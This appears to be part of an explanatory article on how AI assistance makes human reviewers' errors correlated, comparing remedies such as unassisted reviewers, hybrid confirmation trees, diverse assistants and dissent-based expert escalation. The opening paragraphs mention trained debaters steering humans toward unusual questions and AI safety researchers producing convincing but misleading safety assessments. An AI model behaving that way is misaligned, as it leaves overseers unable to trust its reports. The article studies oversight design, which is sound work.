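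*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post about AISI's work on debate, separates the two kinds of error in a similar way. Repeating a question enough times can overcome random mistakes in human answers, but getting around systematic mistakes requires asking different questions. The post also warns that trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions, so people who are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the questions they actually face.

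The same problem could affect decisions about whether an AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments without intending to deceive. For example, ten papers that each suggest a model is safe can be strong evidence if their errors are independent, but not much stronger than a single paper if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

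### Keeping some reviewers unassisted

The most direct remedy is to have some reviewers work without the AI. The next table compares nine-vote panels, first assuming that unassisted reviewers make independent errors, and then assuming that some claims are hard for both people and the AI.

| The nine votes | Independent errors | Some claims hard for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nine assisted reviewers | 85.3% | 85.3% |
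| Four assisted and five unassisted | 92.4% | 87.2% |
| Nine unassisted reviewers | 95.1% | 89.6% |
| Eight unassisted and the AI's own verdict | 96.0% | 88.5% |

However, each unassisted reviewer is less accurate and probably slower. With three reviewers per claim, an assisted panel still does better in both versions of the example, and an unassisted panel overtakes it only with five.

*Beyond AI advice* tests the hybrid confirmation tree, an arrangement that needs fewer people. One person and the AI judge an item separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI help. In the running example, if errors are independent, this method is 88.1% accurate and needs the second person for only 32.5% of claims. Nine assisted reviewers reach 85.3% accuracy in the same example.

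The researchers compared this method with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, which contained over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. The method was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 points overall, and needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations at detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

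This remedy didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes. Accuracy was 10.4 points higher than with AI advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. People in these datasets tended to stick with their first answer after seeing the advice, adopting correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time but resisting wrong advice 80% of the time. An independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right, and against it in only 47% when it was wrong. The method gained accuracy by making more use of a mostly correct AI, so it would be a poor choice for a publisher mainly worried about the AI's errors.

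### Different assistants, or evidence without verdicts

Another option is to give reviewers different assistants. Suppose there are three groups of three reviewers, and each group has its own assistant, as accurate and persuasive as the one in the running example. If the assistants make their mistakes independently, panel accuracy rises from 85.3% to 95.1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, because all three fail together on some claims, accuracy rises only to 91.3%.

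Choosing assistants from different companies isn't enough to make their errors independent. In Kohli's study, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. A publisher would have to measure how often the assistants make the same errors on its own claims, then pay for and maintain several systems. Showing several assistants' answers to the same reviewer can also cause problems. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that disagreement among advisers can confuse people and reduce their confidence, while agreement can pressure them to conform.

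Reviewers can also share an assistant's evidence without seeing its verdict. In the DeepMind study, people who saw only search results and quotations were right on 64% of the low-confidence sentences that the AI got wrong. On sentences the AI got right, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 86% for people who saw its full output. Jain and colleagues found under-reliance with every kind of assistance. The benefit to real panels is also uncertain, because in their final wave the votes of reviewers with evidence were hardly better than those of unassisted reviewers. Everyone still reads the same quotations, so a misleading selection could mislead the whole panel.

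A publisher that can't change the assistance can still change how it counts the reviewers' votes. In the running example, at least two of nine assisted reviewers reject the AI's verdict on 56% of the claims it gets wrong, but on only 7% of the claims it gets right. If the publisher sent every claim with at least two rejections to an expert, the expert would check about 14.5 of every 100 claims. If the expert is right on 90% of those, overall accuracy rises from 85.3% to 92%.

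*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) examines how many votes a panel should require for approval. In 174,384 votes by 28 language models, a threshold based on the seriousness of each type of error reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Any such rule depends on some reviewers continuing to disagree with the assistant. If the share who resist a wrong verdict falls from 20% to 5%, two or more of the nine reviewers will dissent on only 7% of the claims the assistant gets wrong, and the expert will not see the other 93%.
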